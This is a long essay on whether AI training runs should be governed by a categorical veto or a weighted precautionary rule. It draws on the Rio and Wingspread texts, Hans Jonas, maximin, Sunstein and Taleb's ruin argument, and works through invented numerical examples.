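# Categorical and Weighted Precautionary Rules for Governing AI Development

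## The two rules and the choice they govern

A precautionary principle is a rule that calls for or permits action against a possible harm before scientists have established that the harm will occur. Such rules developed in environmental policy. Steel notes in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* that they have spread since the 1980s through international agreements on ozone-depleting chemicals, biodiversity and climate change. In AI governance, they matter most when deciding whether to let a developer train a model much stronger than any existing one while experts disagree about whether such a model could end humanity.

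A categorical rule, or veto, forbids a training run once the threat it poses to humanity's existence is credible, whatever the run's benefits. A weighted rule requires precautions in proportion to the threat, taking their burden into account, so the run can go ahead if the safeguards are good enough.

The decision is still open. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of the companies that build frontier models (models at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time) signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that there is a real risk that AI capability will accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, and that the world lacks the tools to slow the whole field deliberately. In September, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called on AI developers, including Anthropic, to improve their strongest models more slowly.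 *Who Can Say No?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, put the risk that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. Hubinger added that the company does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks.

Other specialists are much less worried, and some object to the question. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the species. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) uses their answers as a benchmark for language models' estimates. The researchers' median was 5% and their mean 16.2%, and the middle 90% of their answers ran from 0% to 70%. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of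 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, received the survey but declined to fill it in. He complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of the questions start from an "existential-risk perspective" and that some ask respondents to assume that machines will one day outperform people at every task. A team at University College London later surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers. Karanam, reporting for the team in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, writes that researchers do not seem to be concerned.

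So whoever decides on the next training run has to decide without an agreed probability of harm. Environmental negotiators faced the same problem with pollutants, and the rules they wrote are the usual starting point for precautionary rules on AI.

### Harm, evidence and response

The philosopher Neil Manson argued in 2002 that every precautionary rule has the same three parts. The damage condition specifies the harm, the knowledge condition specifies how much anyone must know about the link between the activity and that harm, and the remedy specifies what to do once both conditions are met. Together, the two conditions form the trigger, the point at which the rule starts to apply. *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* (Turner and Hartzell, 2004) sets out this structure before criticising what people have built on it.

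Adjusting any of the three parts can produce quite different rules. Steel gives two examples. One rule bans an activity if it might lead to irreversible harm. The other applies only when there is some scientific evidence of irreversible harm, and then requires only a switch to a substitute, if a feasible one exists. Both are precautionary, so a precautionary rule does not have to impose a ban.

Turner and Hartzell sort the remedies into abstinence, prevention, mitigation and amelioration. For a training run, abstinence means not training the model. Prevention means lowering the chance of disaster, for instance by testing the model in isolation. Mitigation limits the damage if something goes wrong, and amelioration repairs it afterwards. Amelioration is impossible after extinction, since nobody would be left to repair anything. That is one reason why people debating existential threats turn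 so quickly to whether the activity should happen at all.

### Rio and Wingspread

Two texts dominate the discussion. In June 1992, governments meeting in Rio de Janeiro adopted the 27 principles of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Under Principle 15, states are to apply the precautionary approach widely, "according to their capabilities". The rule itself is in the principle's second sentence, which bars states from using a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason for "postponing cost-effective measures to prevent environmental degradation" where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage".

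The other text came from a smaller, less official meeting in January 1998, when 32 scientists, lawyers, treaty negotiators and activists met at Wingspread, the headquarters of the Johnson Foundation in Wisconsin. The Science and Environmental Health Network, which convened the meeting, published their statement in *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998). Under the statement, people should take precautionary measures when an activity "raises threats of harm to human health or the environment", "even if some cause and effect relationships" still lack full scientific proof. The burden of proof falls on "the proponent of an activity, rather than the public", and people should use an open and democratic process to examine every alternative, including doing nothing.

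The Rio text covers only serious or irreversible damage, while the Wingspread statement covers any harm to health or the environment. Only the Rio text limits the response to cost-effective measures. The Wingspread participants complained that cost-benefit analysis (comparing options by the sum of their benefits and costs, each multiplied by its probability) gives new products the benefit of the doubt.

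The two sentences differ most in what they require. Read literally, the second sentence of Principle 15 only rules out one excuse for delay. Turner and Hartzell point out that someone who takes no precautions still conforms to it, as long as they don't justify this by citing scientific uncertainty. An AI developer who skipped a safety test because it was too expensive, or because a rival might train first, would not violate it. (The principle's legal force is a separate matter.) Wingspread's participants wrote that people *should* take measures, which is an instruction to act.

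Critics seem too quick to conclude that the Rio wording is true but trivial because no reasonable person demands complete certainty before taking precautions. As Turner and Hartzell suggest, the drafters probably had in mind opponents of climate regulation who wanted to wait until all the evidence was in. The wording would also matter for AI, where estimates run from 0% to 70% and "the science is not settled" could be used to justify delay indefinitely. The entry *Precautionary Principles* in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a reading on which Principle 15 limits the arguments that decision-makers may accept, and therefore the methods they may use. On that reading, a method that stalls whenever probabilities are missing would be unacceptable.

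Still, a rule that only removes uncertainty as an excuse for inaction does not determine what a regulator should do about a training run. The weighted rule therefore goes further than the Rio text on which it is modeled. Like that text, it concerns serious harm, applies even when the science is unsettled, and calls for cost-effective measures, but it makes those measures a duty. It also needs proportionality, the requirement that a precaution be no more burdensome than the threat warrants. Part of Steel's account of proportionality is efficiency, which means choosing the less burdensome of the precautions that a rule can consistently recommend.

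In AI, the burden of proof could by itself decide whether development proceeds. On present evidence, most training runs would go ahead if regulators had to show that a model is dangerous before stopping it, but many would be stopped if the developer had to show that the model is safe. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the proponent has to prove safety only up to some threshold, not with absolute certainty as is often assumed, and that the real dispute is over where to set the threshold. The entry also gives a practical reason for putting the burden on the developer. A company that must demonstrate safety has an incentive to investigate, whereas one whose product is presumed safe until someone proves otherwise may prefer not to.

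Ethics Unwrapped, an ethics education project at the University of Texas, applied both texts to AI and doubted that they help much. It objects first that experts disagree so strongly that it is unclear whether the evidence meets the knowledge condition and triggers the principle. That depends on what the condition requires. If any imaginable danger can meet it, the principle would apply to nearly everything. Turner and Hartzell worry instead that a demanding condition leaves the rule unable to operate under scientific uncertainty, which is the situation it was meant to address.

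### Existential threats and missing probabilities

An existential threat is a threat of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A catastrophic threat is one of very large-scale harm from which humanity could recover. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that an existential claim must therefore explain both how an AI system could do enormous damage and how events would lead to extinction or permanent loss despite the remaining chances of survival or recovery.

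*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gathered the judgments of 272 experts on 24 AI risks. It gave more than a million deaths, or more than $100 billion in financial loss, as examples of a catastrophic outcome. For 18 of the risks, the experts put the probability of such an outcome between 2025 and 2030 above 10%. A veto triggered by "catastrophic" risks would therefore cover most of the 24, including harms like false information that nobody expects to cause human extinction. Defenders of a veto usually want a narrower trigger.

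The other distinction concerns what people know about the odds. Decision theorists speak of risk when the possible outcomes and their probabilities are known, as in roulette. Under Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, people know the possible outcomes but cannot assign them probabilities. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds a third category, ignorance, in which even some of the possible outcomes are unknown.

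It is unclear how closely a frontier training run resembles roulette, where the odds are known. Researchers give probabilities when surveyed, but the answers range from 0% to 70% among people with similar training, which suggests that they aren't based on a shared body of evidence. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, quoted by Ethics Unwrapped, counts among the hardest cases for precaution those in which an activity has significant benefits, the bad outcome is catastrophic, and its probability is "difficult or impossible to specify". Frontier AI meets all three conditions. A veto looks more attractive as the odds become harder to estimate, because it requires only a credible threat, while weighing requires at least a rough probability.

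### Trigger, strictness and override

How narrow a precautionary rule's trigger is, how strict its response is, and whether benefits can override it all vary independently. People often call a rule "strong" or "weak" as though these were one quantity.

A rule that applies only to threats of extinction and then requires an outside audit has a very narrow trigger and a mild response. The Wingspread statement has a much broader trigger, any threat of harm, but it leaves open which measures people should take. It is therefore not a veto, despite its reputation as the strong version of the precautionary principle. The philosopher Martin Peterson gives a rule that is a veto, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reproduces. It tells the decision-maker to exclude any act that has a non-zero probability of an outcome worse than some fixed level. The range of harms it covers can be as narrow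 as one likes, depending on where that level is set. The rule requires almost no evidence, and no benefit can restore an excluded option.

A categorical rule for AI need not use Peterson's evidence condition. It can instead require that the threat be credible, though what counts as credible is open to argument. It must still exclude options that pose such a threat, without weighing the threat against their benefits. Defenders of the rule need a reason for refusing this trade-off, and they have looked for one in Hans Jonas's ethics of responsibility towards future humanity and in maximin, the decision rule that picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

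A weighted rule can also ban a run if the run's dangers outweigh its benefits and no safeguard changes that. This ban is as firm as a veto, except that greater benefits could lift it.

### A training run in numbers

An example with invented figures shows exactly how the rules differ. Suppose that a training run would bring benefits worth $2 trillion but carries a 0.1% chance of human extinction, and that humanity's survival is worth $8,000 trillion. That is about $1 million for each of the eight billion people now alive, not counting later generations.

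Expected loss is the probability of disaster multiplied by the value the disaster would destroy. Here it is 0.1% of $8,000 trillion, or $8 trillion. That is four times the $2 trillion benefit, so the weighted rule forbids the run. The break-even risk is the probability of disaster at which expected loss equals expected benefit. It is calculated by dividing the benefit by the value at stake, which here gives 2 ÷ 8,000, or 0.025%. The weighted rule forbids the run above that risk and permits it below.

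If the developer adds a safety measure that costs $0.3 trillion and cuts the chance of extinction to 0.01%, the expected loss falls to $0.8 trillion. Subtracting both amounts from the run's $2 trillion benefit leaves a net gain of $0.9 trillion, so the weighted rule allows the run.

| Option | Chance of extinction | Expected loss | Net value | Weighing | Strict veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train without the measure | 0.1% | $8 trillion | −$6 trillion | Refuses | Refuses |
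| Train with the measure | 0.01% | $0.8 trillion | +$0.9 trillion | Allows | Refuses |
| Do not train | 0% (assumed) | $0 | $0 | Always open | Always open |

A strict veto prohibits both versions because it allows no chance of extinction, even one in ten thousand. If the run brought $10 trillion, even the unguarded version would come out $2 trillion ahead of not training. The weighted rule would still require the safety measure, which removes $7.2 trillion of expected loss at a cost of $0.3 trillion, but the veto would prohibit the run with or without the measure.

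The example makes weighing easier by supplying the probabilities, but knowing the break-even risk partly makes up for not having them. A regulator who cannot say whether the danger is 0.1% or 5% can still refuse the unguarded run, because both figures are above the break-even risk of 0.025%. The median answer in the 2023 survey was two hundred times the break-even risk, although it covered permanent disempowerment as well as extinction, and all future AI advances rather than a single run. The guarded run is harder for the weighted rule, because the regulator has to know that the safety measure lowers the danger to 0.01%, or at least below the new break-even risk of about 0.021%. Under Knightian uncertainty, nobody can supply that probability.

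## Hans Jonas's duty never to stake humanity's existence

Hans Jonas (1903–1993), a German-born Jewish philosopher, argued in *The Imperative of Responsibility* that when humanity itself is at stake, people should not wait for an estimate of the probability of disaster before acting. The book appeared in German in 1979 and in English in 1984. Jonas was writing about ecological damage and the technical alteration of human beings, but his central argument applies to any technology that could end human life or permanently degrade it.

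Jonas thought that earlier moral philosophy dealt with people who live at the same time and can make claims on one another. Kant's best-known test is whether everyone could act on the same principle without contradiction, and a whole generation could pass it while ruining the next. Henriques (2025), in *Entre a destruição e a redenção*, cites economic growth, which everyone can consistently want even if it wrecks the environment for their descendants. Jonas therefore proposed a new imperative, to act so that the effects are "compatible with the permanence of genuine human life".

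The word "genuine" extends the duty beyond survival. Jonas worried about future people who had lost their dignity and were content without it. They would never complain about what their ancestors had done, and he thought this would be a worse indictment of those ancestors than any complaint. An AI system that kept people comfortable while making every important decision for them would seem to violate the imperative without killing anyone. This breadth also makes the duty harder to apply, because regulators would agree far more easily on what extinction is than on what counts as a genuine human life. *Responsibility to Others in the Future* (2021) notes that the philosopher Dieter Birnbacher found Jonas's "idea of man" unclear.

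### The heuristics of fear

Jonas called his method for identifying such losses the heuristics of fear. He argued that people recognise an evil sooner than a good, and might never praise health if nobody fell ill. In his view, they should therefore imagine losing things to find out which deserve protection. He held that they have a duty to work out a technology's long-range effects, and a further duty to let those effects move them, even though the harm will fall on strangers. *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'* (Dinneen, 2014) contrasts this fear, which people have to cultivate, with the fear of violent death in Thomas Hobbes's political philosophy, which comes by itself when danger is near.

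People cannot learn how likely a loss is by imagining it. Jonas accepted that long-range forecasts are unreliable, because society and the biosphere are too complex to calculate and nobody can predict future inventions. Anyone can therefore answer a forecast of a bad outcome by saying that a good one is just as possible, and then act on whichever forecast suits them. AI developers are in this position because expert estimates diverge so widely. Jonas's rule for the highest stakes was to give "the prophecy of doom priority over the prophecy of bliss".

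Jonas defended the rule partly by comparing an experiment to a shot at a target, which can miss in countless ways. Evolution can survive its misses because it takes small steps and never puts everything at risk at once. Modern technology combines many small steps into one enormous one and leaves no time to correct mistakes. It also gathers momentum, so people are freest at the first step and should be most careful there. Humanity also has a great deal to lose, because evolution has produced beings who can tell good from bad, and Jonas thought that no gain could justify risking their loss. He answered the charge of pessimism by saying that the greater pessimists are those who think so little of the existing world that they would risk it for an improvement.

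Whether there is time to correct mistakes is a factual question, and the answer differs between AI projects. A developer can withdraw or retrain a faulty model as long as people control it. Jonas's argument is much stronger for a system that might escape control, because people might be unable to correct even the first serious mistake.

A regulator who follows the rule will learn little from false alarms, because a disaster that a warning prevented looks the same as one that was never coming. Jonas used this weakness to defend the rule. He wrote that it would be unjust to mock alarmists when things turn out well, because their warning may be the reason: "To have been wrong may be their merit." Dinneen quotes this with approval.

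### What a person may wager

Giving more weight to bad forecasts does not by itself justify a veto. Jonas justifies one by treating every action with an uncertain result as a wager and asking what the person acting may stake.

Jonas thinks people may gamble with what is their own, even rashly. He also thinks nobody could live by a rule against ever gambling with what belongs to others. Human affairs are so entangled that almost any action puts someone else's interests at risk, and doing nothing does not avoid the problem. He does rule out recklessness with other people's interests, such as risking something important to them for a trivial purpose.

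Jonas is stricter when the stake is everything another person has, above all their life. Nobody may stake that for personal advantage, or even to save their own life. He makes an exception for political leaders in an extreme emergency, with decisions about war in mind. They may risk the nation's whole existence to avert the greatest evil but never to win the greatest good, because, he reasoned, people can live without the highest good but not with the highest evil.

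This permission assumes the leader knows that humanity and the living world will continue if a gamble with a city or a nation fails. Jonas therefore denied that a leader may use means that could destroy humanity, even to save the nation. His general principle is that the existence or essence of humanity as a whole must never become "a stake in the hazards of action". Claremont Review of Books' *Technology Philosophy and Faith* presents this principle as a counter to unlimited trust in technological progress.

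Staking humanity differs from staking a nation partly because of consent. A national leader can at least hope that the people he represents would understand the decision, but nobody can expect future generations to agree to their own non-existence or to a life unworthy of human beings. With AI, the objection also applies to people alive today, because a company that trains a dangerous model has no mandate from the eight billion people it puts at risk.

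However, Jonas's argument depends less on consent than it first appears to. He added that even if future humanity agreed to disappear, the living would have to ignore that agreement. He thought an individual may have a right to suicide, but that humanity does not. He also held that people who do not exist have no rights, not even a right to come into existence. If a training run caused extinction, the generations it prevented would never exist to be wronged. The veto therefore has to rest on a duty to keep humanity in existence, which the living owe to no particular future person, and Jonas needed a separate foundation for that duty.

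Jonas also had to explain why the possibility of catastrophe is enough to trigger the duty. Descartes, searching for certain knowledge, treated whatever he could doubt as if it were false. Jonas reversed this method for decisions about humanity's survival and treated a doubtful but possible catastrophe as if it were certain. He compared this to Pascal's wager, in which a chance of eternal happiness outweighs any earthly pleasure. But Jonas objected that Pascal also stakes something infinite, because any existence at all is infinitely more than nothing.

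Jonas would refuse even the guarded run in the numerical example, because he would reject assigning a finite value to humanity's survival. If the loss has no finite value, the break-even risk is zero, however large the benefit.

Taken literally, this would allow any frightening story to stop any project. Jonas did require the feared outcome to be well founded and not just a product of anxiety, but he gave no test for that, so his argument leaves open how a veto should apply to remote possibilities.

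### Supreme evils and AI's promised benefits

In the German text, which the University of Vienna's *Hans Jonas (1903-1993)* reproduces, Jonas wrote that his exception for supreme evils does not cover "the great ventures of technology". He reasoned that people undertake these ventures to keep improving on what they have and, at their most ambitious, to create an earthly paradise, not to save what exists or to end something unbearable.

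Faster economic growth, cheaper services and more leisure fit that description. Medical cures fit it less well, because someone dying of cancer already faces an evil and wants to avert it. Suppose the whole $2 trillion benefit of the example run consisted of lives saved, valued at $1 million each. The run would save two million people, more than twice the guarded run's expected toll of 800,000 deaths (0.01% of eight billion). Jonas's veto would still forbid it, because humanity would survive the loss of those two million people. Anyone who accepts the veto must accept this result and believe that extinction differs in kind from a very large number of deaths.

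The claim that a country must build superintelligence before a hostile rival does is closer to the leader's emergency, because the aim is to prevent subjugation rather than to improve life. Jonas's answer is that saving the nation does not justify risking humanity. That settles what a leader ought to do, but the rival may still take the risk.

The exception is hardest to refuse when AI might prevent another threat to humanity's existence, such as an engineered pandemic. Humanity would then be at stake whether or not the run went ahead, so a rule against staking humanity would not settle which course to take. The duty to keep humanity in existence would presumably favour the less dangerous course, but identifying it would require comparing probabilities, which the veto was supposed to make unnecessary.

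### An absolute duty and a revisable tool

Dinneen writes that scholars generally credit Jonas with the theoretical foundation of the precautionary principle. In *The Roots of Hans Jonas' Ethics of the Future, and Precaution*, Bertrand Guillaume (2019) argues that Jonas's ethics differs greatly from the principle. Jonas wrote of *Vorsicht*, or caution, and never used the German legal term for precaution, *Vorsorgeprinzip*. More importantly, he proposed an absolute moral obligation towards the future, while the legal principle is a tool for managing certain risks. Regulators adjust the legal principle's provisional measures as scientists learn more, but Jonas thought the uncertainty would never go away.

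For AI, the difference would show some years into a halt. Regulators applying the legal principle would review the evidence and might let training resume. On Guillaume's reading of Jonas, more research could not settle what will happen in the distant future, so it is hard to see what would ever lift the ban. Henriques uses Jonas to defend the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2023 call for an indefinite worldwide halt, but asks for restraint only until there is enough data to rule out the bad forecasts. A veto that new evidence can lift seems more workable than Jonas's own version, but it gives up his view that the uncertainty is permanent.

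Guillaume criticises both principles. He argues that economics dilutes the legal one until its criticism of progress is marginal, and he expects it to fail because its content is too weak for the stakes. This objection is less convincing where the stakes enter the calculation, as they do when the weighted rule forbids the unguarded run. Economics would dilute the weighted rule if officials undervalued survival or underestimated the probability of disaster, and both mistakes are easy to make when nobody knows the right figures.

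He criticizes Jonas on political grounds, arguing that Jonas never worked out how a democracy would apply the principle and that relying on fear could interfere with democratic procedures. The book gives grounds for this worry. Jonas doubted that comfortable people would make sacrifices voluntarily, and he considered whether an ecological crisis might require a "well-intentioned, well-informed tyranny" and even a noble lie like the one Plato described. The political theorist Kerry Whiteside concluded that Jonas's reasoning leads to eco-authoritarianism.

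Dinneen replies that these passages themselves use the heuristics of fear. By describing the tyranny that a crisis could make necessary, Jonas hoped to persuade readers to restrain themselves while they still had a choice. He also hoped that people might respond to the grim truth without having to be lied to. This reading is plausible, but it doesn't settle who decides that a threat is well founded, and a rule that favours alarming forecasts gives that decision-maker a lot of power. AI is an easier case in one respect, because a veto on frontier training would directly bind only the developers able to do it, whereas Jonas was thinking about austerity for whole populations. An elected legislature could enact such a veto by its ordinary procedures.

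### From the value of life to a duty

Jonas tried to derive the duty from the nature of life. *Responsibility to Others in the Future* reconstructs his argument from the 1979 book and a later one. Jonas starts from the claim that only something that exists can have value. He holds that the capacity for value is itself valuable, so existence is better than nothingness. He also holds that a possible good ought to become real, and that anyone who can recognize this and act on it is obliged to do so.

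Jonas found such a good in living things, which keep themselves going in the face of death and so are ends in themselves. Responsibility arises when a living thing is vulnerable and within someone's power. His example is a newborn baby, whose mere breathing obliges the people around it to care for it. Humans are the only beings known to be capable of responsibility, so without them there would be none in the world. Their first responsibility is therefore to ensure that responsible beings continue to exist, and to exist in freedom.

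*Responsibility to Others in the Future* argues that one weakness of Jonas's argument is its reliance on an intuition about the newborn that some people may not share, and that a single exception would mean the argument is not universally valid. That standard is too strict, since the existence of a colour-blind person does not disprove colour. But Jonas would still need to show that a person without the intuition is missing something rather than simply holding different values. Guillaume makes the related criticism that Jonas's derivation contains values from the start, which risks circularity, and depends on a rational metaphysics that he never managed to establish. Jonas partly conceded this in an endnote that Dinneen discusses, where he admitted that his basic axiom "exploits a spontaneous preference" for one of two logically possible alternatives.

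The other weakness is that Jonas doesn't explain why only humans can be responsible, which the 2021 article calls dogmatic humanism. AI makes this gap more serious than it was in 1979. If a machine could one day bear responsibility, then responsibility could outlast humanity, and the last step of Jonas's argument would no longer show that humans must survive. A defender of the veto would have to deny that machines could ever bear responsibility, or give some other reason for caring about human beings.

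### The veto without the metaphysics

Other writers have looked for a less demanding foundation. Boehler (2019), in *Was gilt?*, seeks it in what people already take for granted when they enter into dialogue. *Responsibility to Others in the Future* objects to a similar approach by the philosopher Karl-Otto Apel because it treats future people as if they could take part in a relationship with the living. *The Threat of Extinction and the Value of Humanity* (2024), which rereads Jonas in light of AI, keeps only his idea that responsibility includes a duty to perpetuate itself. This argument doesn't depend on any need to create happy people or any claim about humanity's final value, but a responsible machine would be a problem for it too.

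Henriques takes the imperative as an axiom, as Jonas does when he first states it, and appeals to the care that people already feel for children. His case for a halt rests on an asymmetry. If the critics of AI are right and development continues, everyone dies, but if the enthusiasts are right and development stops, the world loses only some technological progress and competition. This reasoning resembles maximin and assumes that delay would do no harm worse than lost progress, which the medical example makes doubtful.

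Much of the wager argument survives without these foundations. We can accept, without a theory of being, that a company may not stake the lives of eight billion people for an improvement they never agreed to. This principle supports a strong presumption against a dangerous training run, and it depends only on people who are alive now. But Jonas allowed a leader to stake whole populations to avert a supreme evil, and the presumption has the same exception for anything short of humanity as a whole. To make the prohibition absolute, he needed the further claim that humanity's existence is an unconditional duty, which he could not prove.

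## Maximin and ruin as arguments for a veto

Other writers defend strict precaution without relying on Jonas's unconditional duty. They argue that a sensible person would refuse certain gambles. Some of these writers start from cases where the probabilities are unknown, and others from what happens to people who repeatedly take small risks of losing everything.

### Choosing by the worst outcome

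Maximin picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. These are the payoffs of the example training run, in trillions of dollars:

| Option | If all goes well | If the run causes extinction | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train without the safety measure | +2 | about −8,000 | about −8,000 |
| Train with the safety measure | +1.7 | about −8,000 | about −8,000 |
| Do not train | 0 | does not arise | 0 |

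Maximin rules out training, and would still do so if the benefit were a hundred times larger. The table contains no probabilities because maximin doesn't use them, which is why the rule appeals to people who think nobody knows them. But ignoring probabilities is also a defect. The safety measure cuts the chance of extinction by 90%, which makes no difference under maximin because the worst outcome stays the same. A regulator who followed maximin and had to allow one of the two runs would pick the one without the safety measure, because the measure costs $0.3 trillion.

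The philosopher John Rawls used maximin to defend his principles of justice, but he thought it suited only special circumstances. In 2006 Stephen Gardiner turned Rawls's description of those circumstances into a precautionary principle. Gardiner imagines a choice between two options. With the first, you either receive $100 or get shot. With the second, you either receive $50 or get a slap on the wrist. You might reasonably choose the first if you knew that the chance of being shot was one in ten million, but if you knew nothing about the odds, the extra $50 would hardly seem worth the risk.

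Gardiner would apply maximin when decision-makers have no reliable probabilities, care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and could not accept one of the risky option's possible outcomes. He also requires the threat to be realistic, so that people cannot stop a project by inventing a catastrophe.

### Does AI meet Gardiner's conditions?

Human extinction is clearly an unacceptable outcome. The condition on probabilities is harder to assess, because a regulator may not know the exact probability but still know some limits on it. Sunstein calls this bounded uncertainty and distinguishes it from pure uncertainty, where people know nothing about the odds. The distinction matters in the example because maximin changes the decision on the unguarded run only if the risk might be below the break-even level of 0.025%. This is possible, since expert estimates for AI start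 at 0%.

A rule for people who have no probabilities can still require them to judge whether a threat is realistic, even though that involves a rough judgment of probability. An engineer can see that a bridge might collapse under a heavy truck without being able to state the odds. But Gardiner's conditions, like Jonas's demand that a threat be well founded, do not settle how much evidence is enough.

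The maximin argument is weakest in requiring that people care little about the potential gains they would give up. Gardiner thought climate policy met this requirement because the world economy could manage the cost of stabilising emissions, especially compared with the damage climate change might do. Sunstein doubts this even for climate policy, since much higher energy prices would increase poverty and unemployment. He adds that eliminating the worst-case scenarios of AI would also eliminate extraordinary gains in health, safety and income. Patients whose diseases a stronger model might help cure, for example, would care a great deal about those gains.

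A defender of the veto can answer that the ban covers only the most dangerous runs. People would keep the models they have and forgo only what a stronger one would add, perhaps for a few years. This reply helps, but its strength depends on how much existing models can do.

The defender can also compare the gain with the possible loss, as Gardiner did for climate change. The run's $2 trillion is one four-thousandth of the value at stake, so AI would easily meet the condition. But the weighted rule makes the same comparison. On either reading, if the gains were large enough, the condition would fail and the ban would lift. Gardiner's rule is therefore a conditional ban, and someone who wants a veto that no benefit can override needs a further argument.

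*There is no core to precaution*, a reply to Gardiner, makes the broader objection that precaution is a collection of practices suited to different stages of handling a danger, which no single decision rule can capture. That seems right about AI policy as a whole, where testing, monitoring and emergency planning all have a place. But someone must still decide whether the next run goes ahead, and Gardiner's rule is meant for decisions like this.

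### Sunstein's four objections

Sunstein criticises the precautionary principle in general but has long defended a version of it for catastrophes. In *Reconstructing the Precautionary Principle* (2005), he proposed an Anti-Catastrophe Principle, under which regulators who face catastrophic risks without probabilities might do best to follow maximin. *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006) gave three grounds for precautions against worst-case scenarios: people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of a catastrophic loss, politicians delay when precautions cost money now and bring benefits only in the distant future, and risk differs from uncertainty. A regulator could address the first two by calculating expected losses correctly and acting on them promptly. Only the difference between risk and uncertainty gives a reason to replace weighing with another rule.

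In later work, Sunstein considers four objections to maximin, from weakest to strongest. The first is that Gardiner's argument is trivial, because people should obviously remove an uncertain danger of catastrophe if they can do so at almost no cost. Sunstein accepts that real disputes are rarely like this, and concludes that the question worth asking is whether regulators should follow maximin when it is expensive.

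Economists also objected to Rawls that maximin makes sense only for people who are infinitely risk-averse. Suppose one option offers near-certain wealth with a one-in-a-million chance of a terrible outcome. The alternative offers a 60% chance of a very bad outcome and a 40% chance of one just short of terrible. Maximin picks the alternative, which seems absurd. Sunstein replies that he defends maximin for cases without known probabilities, and this example supplies them. He concedes that the objection can succeed under bounded uncertainty, if regulators know that every probability in the range is small. When extinction is at stake, however, even a small probability may be enough for a weighted rule to reject the risky option too.

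Some economists deny that Knightian uncertainty exists. Milton Friedman held that we may treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event, because their choices reveal what those probabilities are. Sunstein answers that an observer could also infer probabilities from the choices his two Labradors make about cars and strangers, but the dogs would not therefore know the odds. He asks on what basis anyone could put the chance of horrific harm from AI in the next 50 years at 10% rather than 60%.

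He also rejects, as arbitrary, the rule that people who know nothing should treat all the possibilities as equally likely. Under that rule, a regulator who lists two outcomes for a training run, success and extinction, would give extinction a probability of 50%. If the regulator divided success into nine kinds, that probability would fall to 10%, although nobody had learned anything about the model.

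Sunstein finds one objection strongest, that pure uncertainty is rare. Regulators can often say at least that a risk lies between, for example, 1% and 5%. He grants this but insists that cases of pure uncertainty do occur and that people are living with some of them now.

Sunstein's conclusion is more moderate than maximin. He thinks regulators should ask how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and what they would lose by avoiding it. Maximin would ban a technology that might bring in $2 billion a year but could at worst lose $10 million, and Sunstein would not follow it in that case. He also imagines a society that faces as many as a thousand possible catastrophes of unknown probability. If it paid to eliminate each of them, it could become desperately poor and have no money left to address dangers that were almost certain to occur.

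Sunstein thinks maximin makes most sense when one option's worst case is far worse than the others', the options' potential gains do not differ hugely, and following the rule does not require giving up a great deal. He considers strong protective measures reasonable when the probability of a catastrophe is unknown and waiting for more information would be imprudent, and he names AI as an example. In this report's example, that could mean requiring the $0.3 trillion safety measure rather than banning the run. He also tells regulators to consider the best cases, because a new technology may offer miracles.

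### Small risks that end in ruin

If no gain could make up for the loss, it would not matter how much people care about the gains. The probability theorist Nassim Taleb and four co-authors argue for precaution on this basis in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (Taleb, Read et al., 2014). They start from what insurers call ruin, a loss from which nobody can recover. For example, a gambler who loses an entire fortune cannot win it back because there is no money left to bet.

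Suppose that each exposure to a danger brings ruin with probability *p*, and that the exposures are independent. The chance of surviving *n* of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. However small *p* is, this shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. With the risks of the two example runs, the chance of ruin rises as follows:

| Number of runs | Chance of ruin at 0.1% per run | Chance of ruin at 0.01% per run |
|---|---|---|
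| 1 | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 9.5% |

With the safety measure, it takes ten times as many runs to reach the same danger. Unless something else changes, the measure only delays the disaster.

Repetition usually makes gambling safer. The philosopher Lara Buchak compares a coin flip that pays $10 or nothing with a guaranteed $4. Cautious and adventurous people may disagree about a single flip, but over a long series the flips will almost certainly average close to $5, so nearly everyone should prefer them. The average is a good guide because a player who loses one flip can play the next. But a player who is ruined can't keep playing to collect the later winnings.

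In the version where the unguarded run brings $10 trillion, it comes out $2 trillion ahead. A thousand such runs, stopping if extinction occurs, have an expected net value of about $1,265 trillion, yet humanity has only a 37% chance of surviving the series. The average is high because the surviving histories collect $10,000 trillion each. It also includes profits made before extinction in the other histories, though nobody would be left to enjoy them.

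A defender of weighing can reply that if all later gains depend on surviving today's run, the value of survival should include them, and $8,000 trillion is too low. A higher value would lower the break-even risk and might rule out the whole series. Taleb and colleagues reject this kind of repair. They measure harm by how long the destruction lasts, so they count a permanent loss as infinite. Multiplied by any non-zero probability, it is still infinite, and no finite benefit can balance it. They conclude that people should treat any genuine risk of total ruin "as if it were inevitable".

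If extinction counts as an infinite loss, however, the guarded and unguarded runs both have an infinite expected loss, so the calculation cannot show that the guarded one is safer. Not training would also have an infinite expected loss if it left any chance of extinction. To avoid this, Taleb and colleagues treat some risks as having practically zero probability, on the grounds that life has survived trillions of natural variations over three billion years. That is sensible, but someone then has to judge which probabilities are close enough to zero to ignore.

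Their veto covers only harm that can spread through a whole system and cannot be undone. They exclude small-scale nuclear power because an accident would do local damage, but they include genetically modified crops, which can crossbreed with wild plants and spread beyond anyone's control. The paper does not discuss AI, but by its criteria a model that its developers can shut down in one data centre would resemble a small reactor, while one that might copy itself across the internet would resemble the crops.

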